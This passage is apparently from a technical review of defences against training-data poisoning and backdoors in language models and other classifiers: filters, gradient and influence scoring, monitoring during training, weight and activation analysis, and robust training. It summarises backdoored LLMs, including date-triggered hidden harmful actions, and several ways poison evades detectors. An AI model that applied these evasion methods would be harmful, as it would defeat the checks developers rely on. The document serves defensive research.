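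A filter that flags high-perplexity text can miss fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on three datasets that contained a backdoor. Set to flag fewer than 5% of clean samples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. The poison was more fluent than the clean text. In a set of social media posts, its median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for the real posts. On two of the datasets, a filter for low perplexity would have ranked a poisoned sample as more suspicious than a clean one over 90% of the time, but a developer would have had no reason to choose that filter in advance.

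Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison behind gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting takes much more compute than filtering because a model has to generate the whole text again.

### Outlier tests on representations

An outlier test represents each sample as a list of numbers, often taken from inside a trained model, and flags samples that lie far from the others. Koh and colleagues tested five kinds of filter on simple classifiers. The first measured a sample's distance from the centre of its class, and the second measured that distance only along the line between the two classes. The third measured the distance to the nearest neighbours, the fourth flagged samples that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the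 data, and the fifth flagged samples with a high training loss.

These filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, because none had been designed to evade them. Attacks that were designed to evade them got through. A filter learns what is normal from data that already includes the poison, so poisoned samples can make one another look normal. Other filters are harder to influence this way, but an attacker who knows their rules can limit the search to samples that pass. Even with the filters in place, 3% poison raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%.

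*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes this weakness to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) later found a similar weakness in text. It tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, and most configurations found none of the poison.

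*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. Its poisoned samples are short, ordinary answers that train a model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, without ever mentioning it. Word-frequency filters and language-model judges flagged less than 6% of these samples, about the same share as in clean data, even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked. After training on data filtered by each of four outlier tests, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the promoted subject as its favourite in 30% to 82% of answers. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

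The outlier tests were at a disadvantage because every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. Draganov and colleagues also did not try to damage an ability such as coding. Against a cruder backdoor marked by an odd word, their word-frequency filter caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones.

Extracting the representations takes about as much compute as running a perplexity filter with a model of the same size. Comparing them can take more. A full nearest-neighbour search over 100 million documents involves about 5 quadrillion pairs, so a developer would have to use approximate methods.

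### Scoring by gradient

Unlike the earlier checks, which are based on a sample's content, a gradient score estimates the effect of training on the sample. The developer uses a trusted model to calculate the gradient of the loss on the sample and on a small set of clean reference text. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a training step on the sample will make the model worse at predicting the reference text.

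Researchers have mostly used such scores to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's tendency to start its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in a refusal, rather than "Sure", then removes the fine-tuning samples whose gradients would weaken that tendency most. One test prompt was enough for a useful score, and scoring took about as much computation as one pass of fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the remaining samples complied with fewer than 6% of harmful requests. A developer worried about general damage could replace the refusal measure with the loss on clean text.

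In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues made the method fast enough for larger datasets by compressing the gradients and calculating them only for a model's last four blocks of layers. They scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities.

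Their method also distinguished insecure code from similar secure code, using only how well each sample's gradient matched the harmful answers of a model trained on the insecure code. It ranked the insecure sample higher in 86.5% of pairs for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (guessing would give 50%). The test needed harmful answers from a model already trained on the insecure code, so a developer couldn't run it in the same form before training.

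Full influence scores, which also account for the curvature of the loss, take much more compute. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of the largest Olmo 3 pretraining run would take about 44,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 3% of the GPU time used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. The slower method would take more than 60%.

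Coalson and colleagues also found that standard influence scores were poor at identifying toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. They got much better results by subtracting each document's influence on harmless text and scoring individual tokens, then penalising the model for predicting the worst ones. Scoring tokens separately could also help find poison, since a short harmful passage may barely affect the score of a long document.

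All these methods need some data that the developer can trust. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier defences assume that the developer has verified clean data, ranging from 100 examples to 20% of the training set. The accuracy of one defence fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank towards 0.5%.

### Weighting the score by importance

Parameter sensitivity could enter a gradient score as a weight:

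score(z) = −Σ Fᵢ · rᵢ · gᵢ(z)

Here gᵢ is the sample's gradient for parameter i, rᵢ is the gradient of the clean reference set, and Fᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information. A high score means the sample's gradient opposes the reference gradient on parameters the model depends on. Without the Fisher weighting, chance agreement across millions of unimportant parameters could hide a harmful update to a few important ones.

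Suppose two parameters have importance 100 and 1, and each has a reference gradient of 0.1. A sample with gradients of −1 and 3 looks helpful because its unweighted score is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Weighting by importance raises the score to 10 − 0.3 = 9.7, which makes the sample look harmful.

As with attacks guided by the loss, the unweighted score already accounts for importance if the training step is small enough. For larger steps, curvature matters too, and the rise in reference loss from one step is about

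−η · Σ rᵢgᵢ + ½η² · Σ Fᵢgᵢ²

where Fᵢ stands in for the curvature. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the sample lowers the loss by 0.002 through the first term and raises it by 0.00545 through the second, so it does harm, as the weighted score predicted. But reversing both of the sample's gradients gives a weighted score of −9.7, which looks very safe, although that sample raises the loss by 0.00745. Estimating the rise in loss directly is therefore a sounder way to use sensitivity than weighting the comparison.

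In a well-trained model, the reference gradient is close to zero, so the direct estimate depends mainly on its second term. That term is large for any sample that strongly affects important parameters, including useful samples such as a difficult proof the model could learn from. The estimate also scores each sample separately, so it can miss damage that many samples cause together.

No published work seems to have tested either score as a detector of poison. Hu, Huang and colleagues use no importance weights, and Reddy and colleagues dropped the curvature correction from the method they built on because they only needed to rank samples. Influence functions divide by curvature instead, because they estimate where the parameters will settle after a long training run. An importance-weighted score is therefore more likely to help with short fine-tuning runs than with pretraining.

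### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

When poison gets past the filters, a developer can use the model's bad behaviour to find the samples responsible, then remove them and train again. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li et al., 2026) needs only one test image that the poison has affected. It calculates each training sample's influence on the model's output for that image, then recalculates it after giving the image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. These changes break the link between the image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned samples almost always drops, while that of clean samples shows no consistent trend. The method flags samples whose influence drops sharply under nearly all the changes.

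Li and colleagues tested this on three attacks and two sets of small photographs, with between 0.25% and 1% of the images poisoned. They counted a method as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after they removed the flagged images and retrained the model. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases, while standard influence functions and the best outlier test each succeeded in three.

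Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective. The method also raised many false alarms, since only 2% to 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned, depending on the case. Accuracy on clean images barely fell.

When a model is slightly worse at everything, there is no single wrong answer to trace back to the training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to trace a broader trait instead. The method uses a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as "evil", to look for the training samples that most strengthen that concept.

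They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, half of each containing bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong mathematics or objectionable opinions. On all four datasets, removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining reduced the trait more than removing the samples chosen by standard influence functions. The method is no faster, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 samples, compared with 1,161 for standard influence functions. A simplified version that only measures how strongly each sample activates the concept took 57 seconds. At those speeds, scoring 100 million documents on the same equipment would take nearly four years with the full method and 66 days with the simplified one.

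The simplified version sometimes failed completely when the bad data was unlike the behaviour of interest, as when wrong mathematics made a model "evil". It did very well on a real set of assistant conversations. Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of it, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100. Kowal and colleagues did not look for planted poison or general loss of ability, and it isn't clear that a single direction represents competence the way one seems to represent malice.

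*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) showed that an attacker can also shift influence scores in whatever way they want by making small changes to the model rather than the data. The paper worked with logistic regression. A developer who scores data with a model downloaded from an untrusted source could face this problem, but using a model trained on verified data avoids it.

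### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate filter mostly flags clean documents when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of poison but wrongly flags 1% of clean text. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. The table shows how this proportion changes when the same corpus contains more poison.

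| Poisoned documents | Poison removed | Clean documents removed | Flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 248 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 100,000 (0.1%) | 99,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 3 million (3%) | 2.97 million | 970,000 | 75% |

General damage probably requires a large share of poison, so an attack on core capabilities would be closer to the bottom row. The false-alarm problem is worst for backdoors, which need very few documents. Many of the hardest cases in the detection literature are therefore less relevant to availability poisoning, provided the filter can recognise the poison at all.

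A pretraining developer can tolerate losing a million documents, since it already discards more than 90% of web pages. Checking the flagged documents by hand is impractical, because at one minute each it would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Automatic removal can also distort the corpus if the filter flags a larger share of documents from some sources than from others, a risk that *TraceGuard* (2026) raises for its own method. Unusual dialects or technical notation could be removed along with the poison.

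An imperfect filter can still be useful. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, so removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents, leaving 100, would probably have prevented it. An attacker would need about 25,000 documents to get 250 past the 99% filter, and that many would be easier to notice.

### What layered checks add

Combining filters can reduce false alarms. If a second filter were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, removing only the documents that both flagged would discard about 10,000 clean documents instead of a million and still catch 245 of the 250 poisoned ones. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both filters may flag the same strange but genuine document.

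Removing every sample that either filter flags discards more clean text, but it forces the attacker to evade both filters at once. This helps most when the filters rely on different evidence. For example, an attacker might cluster poisoned samples tightly to pass a nearest-neighbour test, but deduplication could then catch them if they are near-copies. Combining filters that all measure distance from normal data helps less, because Koh and colleagues evaded a range of them at the same time. Their attacker, however, knew far more than most outsiders would.

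Provenance checks depend on where a document came from, so an attacker can't defeat them by writing better text. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends considering how trustworthy sources are, alongside anomaly detection and training methods that tolerate bad data. Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the finished model. None of the data filters stopped their attack, but asking the poisoned models about their preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for an unpoisoned model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

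## Can damage be seen in the parameters while a model trains?

Poisoned data that gets past the filters changes a model through the gradients it produces, and the developer training the model can record those gradients and the weights they change. Sensitivity monitoring means checking the parameters a model depends on most for unusual changes, during or after training.

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes a simple, early version of this idea by Yang and colleagues. The training program tracks the loss and checks the model's accuracy once the loss has crossed a threshold a certain number of times. The loss signal can be wrong fairly often without causing a problem, because it only determines when to run the accuracy check, which takes more computation.

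### A monitoring loop

A fuller version for a language model would have five steps.

1. Before training, the developer calculates each parameter's Fisher information on trusted text, which ranks the parameters by importance, and saves a copy of the weights.
2. During training, the program logs the length of each batch's gradient. At intervals it also computes the gradient on trusted text and records the angle between the two.
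3. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), it calculates the importance-weighted drift, ½ΣFᵢ(Δθᵢ)², where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of parameter i and Δθᵢ is how far that parameter has moved from its saved value.
4. At the same checkpoints, it measures perplexity on trusted text and runs several groups of benchmarks.
5. When a signal leaves its normal range, the program pauses and repeats the capability tests. If they confirm a loss, the developer looks for the responsible samples in the recent batches, returns to the last good checkpoint and continues without them.

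A pretraining run starts without a trained model to measure, so the developer would have to take the Fisher values and reference weights from a recent checkpoint and update them as the model improves.

Developers of large models already do parts of this for ordinary reasons, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole loop against poisoned data.

| Signal | What it could reveal | Common false alarms | Status |
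|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the batch gradient | Samples that push unusually hard | New domains, ordinary loss spikes | Routine in training; tested against poison on small models |
| Angle to the trusted gradient | Training that works against clean text | New domains, noise in small batches | Tested on small image classifiers |
| Importance-weighted drift | Movement in parameters the model relies on | New domains, learning-rate changes | Only proposed as a poison alarm |
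| Statistics of weight changes | Fine-tuning that differs from a clean run | Different random seeds or training settings | Tested, mostly on backdoors in small models |
| Shifts in internal activations | A change in a known trait | Harmless fine-tuning | Tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Capability tests | Lost ability | Sampling noise, changes in answer format | Routine in training |

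False alarms would be common. When a model starts learning Lithuanian or a chip-design language, its loss is high at first, its gradients are large and its weights move a long way, even though nothing is wrong. Doubling the learning rate also doubles the length of a step, which quadruples the drift it causes. The developer can allow for this by recording normal ranges on a clean run with the same schedule. Even then, a signal that is wrong 2% of the time would raise 20 false alarms over 1,000 checkpoints, so the developer should test the model after an alarm before rolling it back.

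Finding the responsible samples can be quick. Checking the last 100 batches with a gradient score like that of Hu and colleagues takes about as much computation as 100 training steps. Their method also sets its cut-off without needing a prior estimate of how much of the data is harmful.

But rolling back helps only if the poison arrived recently. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads any poison across the batches. If poison makes up 3% of every batch, the batches before the alarm look like all the others, and the earlier checkpoint has trained on the same share of poison. The loop works better when a bad data source enters at one stage of training.

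### What poisoned gradients look like

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared the gradients of poisoned and clean training examples. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell dresses from coats on 10,800 small pictures, then added 100 pictures of a dress with a coat blended in, still labeled "dress". The average poisoned gradient was longer than the average clean one, and the cosine between them was negative, meaning they pointed in partly opposing directions. The difference in length grew when the researchers retrained an already trained network with the same poisoned pictures, because the clean pictures it had already learned produced small gradients.

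A backdoor was visible for less time. When Hong and colleagues added a white square to 1% of the pictures, the gradients differed early in retraining, but the difference had largely faded by the end. The network had learned the square without much conflict with what it had already learned. Poison meant to cause general damage should stay visible for longer, since it has to keep counteracting the clean data.

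However, the researchers knew which pictures were poisoned and could average their gradients separately. A developer's log combines the poisoned and clean gradients. Suppose 1% of a batch is poison whose gradients are 2.5 times as long as the clean ones and point in exactly the opposite direction. The batch gradient is then 0.99 − 0.025 = 0.965 times the clean one. Its direction is the same and it is 3.5% shorter, a change nobody would notice among the normal differences between batches.

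A batch log can look normal even when the damage is complete. Once poisoned training has settled, the average gradient over all the data is zero, as it is after clean training, but the gradient on trusted text is not zero. In the earlier classifier that 189 poisoned points held at w = −0.1, the total gradient is zero, but the clean points alone have a gradient of −0.525. The monitor should therefore log the length of the trusted gradient as well as its angle. This signal might be faint in a language model, because large runs usually stop before the gradient on clean text reaches zero, even without poisoning.

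### Limiting gradients instead of flagging them

Hong and colleagues used these differences to limit the poison without identifying it, an approach they call gradient shaping. They borrowed an algorithm from privacy research, DP-SGD, which replaces each sample's gradient g with

g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

and then adds random noise. With a limit C of 4, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 4 and keeps its direction, while one of length 3 stays as it was.

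The results against general damage were mixed. With 0.4 poisoned pictures for every clean one, random false labels lowered the dress-and-coat classifier's accuracy by 2.8%. Clipping reduced the drop to 1.1%, and noise gave no further benefit. A stronger attack, designed by Steinhardt and colleagues, lowered accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping didn't help against it, and a tight clipping limit increased the drop to 21.7%.

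Hong and colleagues call the stronger attack unrealistic because its poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat picture and 350 copies of two dress pictures. Deduplication would have removed nearly all of this poison. The attack still exposes the weakness of clipping, which limits the effect of each sample but not the number of poisoned samples.

Clipping was more useful against attackers who wanted to flip one chosen prediction with a single poisoned sample. On shopping records, it cut their success rate from 47% to 9%, while the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

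When the attacker could use several poisoned samples, the success rate on the shopping records stayed above 94% despite clipping, but the attacker needed about five samples on average instead of about one. Adding enough noise to lower the success rate to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

Later work by Sosnin and colleagues gives clipping a firmer theoretical basis, since their guarantees rely on it when an attacker can add arbitrary samples. Language-model developers also clip routinely, but usually they clip the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't reduce one sample's influence relative to the rest.

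### Watching the important parameters

The case for sensitivity monitoring is strongest when a model depends on a few weights that normally change little during training. A model has at most a handful of super weights, so logging their values takes almost no effort, and a sudden change in one would be easy to notice.

Poison can damage a model without changing its critical parameters. In the earlier model with curvatures of 100 and 1, an equal push on both parameters did far more damage through the less important one. A monitor that tracked only the important parameter would miss nearly all of that damage, but the importance-weighted drift includes both. A developer should therefore add up this drift over all the parameters and use the short list of critical ones as an extra check.

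Like elastic weight consolidation, the sum can miss harm from many parameters that move together. It also only estimates how much the loss on trusted text has risen, which the developer can measure directly by running the model on that text. Drift is mainly useful for showing the developer where to look, for example when most of it comes from one layer.

Watching particular components could give early warning in one case, when a model fails only after a whole group of them is damaged. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct kept working with any three of its four critical neurons removed but collapsed with all four removed. If training gradually damaged such a group, the weights could show it while perplexity still looked tolerable. No published experiment seems to have logged super weights or critical neurons during a poisoned run, so it is unknown whether poisoned data ever causes such damage.

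Evidence from backdoors suggests that poisoned training spreads its changes widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared poisoned and clean adapters, the small add-on matrices that LoRA fine-tuning produces, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Poisoning made the changes to the feed-forward matrices about 2% to 3% larger on average and those to the attention matrices about 0.4% to 1.4% larger. There was no sign that poisoning concentrated the changes in a few directions.

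### Reading poison from weight changes

Several groups have tried to detect poisoned fine-tuning by comparing a model's weights before and after training. They tested their methods on backdoors, so their detection rates may not apply to poisoning that damages core capabilities.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to carry out a hidden harmful action once the system date reached a chosen year. They also trained a benign twin of each model, using the same recipe but leaving out the poisoned half of the data. They measured drift as the largest shift in the distribution of weight values in any one part of the model. The poisoned model drifted 2.20 times as far as its twin at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion. The difference remained when they compared checkpoints after the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't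 explain it.

A fixed drift threshold would not have worked, because the benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned smaller one. The developer needs the same model trained on clean data for comparison, and one clean run per model doesn't show how much drift varies between clean runs.

That variation can be larger than the effect of the poison. At 1.5 billion parameters, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that a statistic measuring how unevenly fine-tuning changed the model's 196 adapted matrices separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all four clean ones. At 7 billion parameters, the same statistic ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one in only 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the spread among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that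 spread in the larger one, where changing the random seed had a greater effect. The best of 19 statistics caught nine of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

Developers monitoring their own training run have an advantage because they can train a clean comparison model with the same seed. The 7-billion-parameter adapters that shared a seed varied much less across all doses of poison than adapters with different seeds did at a single dose. Nobody seems to have tested how well detection works when the seeds match.

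Results look better in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), which trained a detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every model, the detector then classified 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters without a mistake. With only 50 benign test cases, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The attackers also did not know about the detector.

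Its most useful clues included how strongly each change was concentrated in a single direction, while the overall size of the change was among the least useful. The other study found the opposite. Poisoning therefore doesn't seem to leave one signature in the weights that developers could check for in any model.

Damage may sometimes leave almost no trace in the parameters. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) mapped how much each layer changed during poisoned and harmless fine-tuning and found the two patterns nearly identical. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with clean references, but that the traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

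Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks words by how unusually sensitive a fine-tuned model's early layers have become to them. The method needs clean references because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model already give rankings that correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each word's score with its normal range in several clean fine-tunes. After that correction, the top-ranked word fragment belonged to the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

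An attacker who added Khilar's statistic to the training loss as a penalty hid the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor. Someone who only supplies data cannot change the developer's loss, so this evasion mainly threatens people who download models that others have trained. Khilar also restored every weight he had scanned to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A monitor can therefore find a trace of poisoning in weights that aren't responsible for the behaviour, and resetting those weights may not repair the model.

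### Reading it from activations

Activations, the signals inside a running model, show how changed weights affect the way the model processes actual text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working version of the monitoring loop. Its method is meant to detect when a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice.

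The monitor tracked seven directions in the model's activations, identified before fine-tuning, that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, it ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A small statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of harmful answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if that rate exceeded 6%.

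They tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets it had not seen. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that turned dangerous, it raised the alarm by the time the harmful behaviour appeared.

The false-alarm rate may be lower than it would be in practice, because about 60% of the safe checkpoints came from a dataset that barely moved the models' activations. This dataset, one of three, consisted of number sequences meant to make models harmful, but it failed to do so. Harmless training can cause much larger shifts. In two of the models, training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. The full set of seven numbers helped to separate such cases. For example, two runs on one Llama model had moved equally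 far along the main direction of drift, but one gave harmful answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

Preparing the monitor also took 12 calibration runs per model, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that a new model, a new training method or a longer run may require recalibration. The seven traits do not include competence, so a developer worried about general damage would need a direction that tracks such damage, and nobody has shown that one exists.

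*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) combines weights with activations. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, extracts the main directions of the difference in each layer, and measures the range of activations that ordinary text produces along each direction. When the model is in use, the method flags any input that produces an activation outside that range. In eight of nine backdoor tests, it caught between 93% and 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, and in the ninth it caught 67%. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

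They also tested models that researchers had made to forget a subject, a case closer to lost ability. The method flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about the forgotten material. But it depends on most inputs being normal. If a model has become worse at everything, the damage also affects ordinary text, so nothing falls outside the range.

### Capability tests at checkpoints

Testing the model's capabilities directly avoids most of these problems, because it needs no Fisher values, clean twin or theory about where damage will appear. Measuring perplexity ten times on a million trusted tokens would add about 3% to the computation for a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens, and a negligible amount to pretraining. Calculating drift for a model with 7 billion parameters requires storing the old weights and the Fisher values, which take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Computing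 a gradient on trusted data at every step would double the computation if the trusted batch were as large as the training batch, but doing so every 100 steps would add only 1%.

A capability test detects damage only after it has happened, but regular checkpoints often keep the loss affordable. In a run as expensive as the larger Olmo 3 model's, detecting sudden damage within a day limits the waste to about $50,000. Gradient signals are most useful when checkpoints are rare or when the damage would be hard to notice in a test.

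Mild damage is hard to notice. If a model answers 70% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. Perplexity is more precise but can miss a loss of reasoning ability, as the removal of ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 showed. A developer needs both benchmarks and perplexity, measured on test data from a source the attacker couldn't alter.

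Capability tests also miss backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their poisoned 8-billion-parameter models, and the average scores stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's. The training loss didn't reveal the backdoor either. In one group of four runs that differed only in their seeds, the final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

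An attacker can't hide general damage this way, because it affects ordinary prompts. It is easiest to see in fine-tuning, where the developer can compare every checkpoint with the original model. In pretraining, abilities are still growing, so poison may only slow their growth. The developer has to compare the scores with a forecast, usually based on smaller models, and a shortfall could equally mean that the forecast was wrong.

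## What limits or repairs the damage when detection fails?

Filters miss some poisoned samples, and a capability test reveals damage only after the model has trained on them. A developer can use a training method that limits how much a poisoned sample can change the model, even if nobody detects the sample. Otherwise, the developer has to repair the model afterwards.

### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each sample to a part using a number computed only from that sample's contents, so a poisoned sample can't change where the other samples go. Adding one affects a single model and can flip at most one vote.

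Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for the right answer and 40 for another. Each flipped vote narrows the lead by two, so nine poisoned samples could at most reduce it to 51 against 49. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, a prediction withstands

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added or removed samples, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part. The same 60–40 vote therefore withstands only four altered samples.

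This guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker made the poison, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors. The defense reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images that at least half of the test predictions provably withstand.

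| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote is right less than half the time |

Each of the 3,000 digit models was trained on about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet their vote was usually right. On the harder photographs, using even 50 models greatly reduced accuracy and protected against only nine poisoned images in 50,000. The guarantee is pessimistic about overall accuracy because it assumes the attacker can choose different poison for every test image. An attacker trying to lower overall accuracy has to use one set of poison for all of them.

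Language models need far too much data for this method. If a developer split the 5.9 trillion tokens of the largest Olmo 3 pretraining run into 1,000 parts, each model would get 5.9 billion, and the guarantee could cover at most 500 documents. Poison making up 0.1% of that run would be about 3.5 million documents. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to produce every answer. Since two models rarely write the same sentence, the models would have to vote on each token, and if poison changed the result of one vote, the rest of the text could change too.

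A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to make accurate predictions, a training set of N samples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If so, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. For a model that needs most of the text available, N/n is close to one.

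The method would be more useful if the developer put all of a supplier's data in one part instead of assigning each sample separately. A supplier could then flip only one vote, however much data it contributed. This might be practical for a fine-tuned classifier with a few dozen suppliers.

### Removing outlying gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, keep a single model and remove the samples that pull on it most suspiciously. Their method does choose samples to discard, but it needs no trusted data and no description of the attack. It works in rounds:

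1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate every sample's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its gradient's length in that direction, and remove some of the highest scorers.
5. Train again, and stop when the variation is small enough that no samples need removing.

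The reasoning is that a small group of samples can shift a model only if their gradients are large and point roughly the same way, which increases the spread of gradients in that direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, if the clean gradients don't vary too much, the gradient of the true loss at the final parameters is no larger than about σ√λ, where σ measures the spread of the clean gradients and λ is the poisoned share. This limit doesn't grow with the number of parameters. For a convex loss, it means the model is close to the best one, but a neural network can have a small gradient and still be a bad model.

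When 1% of a spam filter's training data was poisoned, Sever kept the error rate to 7.4%. With other outlier filters it was between 13.4% and 20.5%, and without poison it was 3%. The poison came from strong attacks like those Koh and colleagues had designed to evade outlier filters.

### Both defences against gradient canceling

Lu and colleagues tested Sever against gradient canceling, an attack that makes poisoned data to keep a model at damaged parameters the attacker chose. They let Sever remove as many images as the attacker had added, a number a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows the accuracy lost on handwritten digits, in percentage points. "Valid" means the poisoned images had to stay within the pixel range of the clean ones.

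| Classifier and poisoning ratio | No defence | Sever | Valid poison, no defence | Valid poison, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 0.03 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression, 0.1 | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Logistic regression, 1 | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |
| Convolutional network, 0.03 | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network, 0.1 | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

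Sever removed nearly half of the damage to logistic regression at a poisoning ratio (ε) of 0.03 but very little at 0.1. The cancellation condition suggests that this is because each poisoned sample needs to stand out less when the attacker has more of them. To cancel the average clean gradient, g(μ), the poison's average gradient has to be 1/ε times as large. Relative to the number of clean samples, this adds ε · (‖g(μ)‖/ε)² = ‖g(μ)‖²/ε to the spread, which is 33‖g(μ)‖² at a ratio of 0.03, 10‖g(μ)‖² at 0.1 and ‖g(μ)‖² at 1.

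For logistic regression, restricting the pixel range limited the damage more than Sever did at every poisoning ratio. Sever requires training the model at least twice if it removes any data, which rules it out for large pretraining runs. It is more plausible for fine-tuning, although a developer would have to compress the gradients of a model with billions of parameters.

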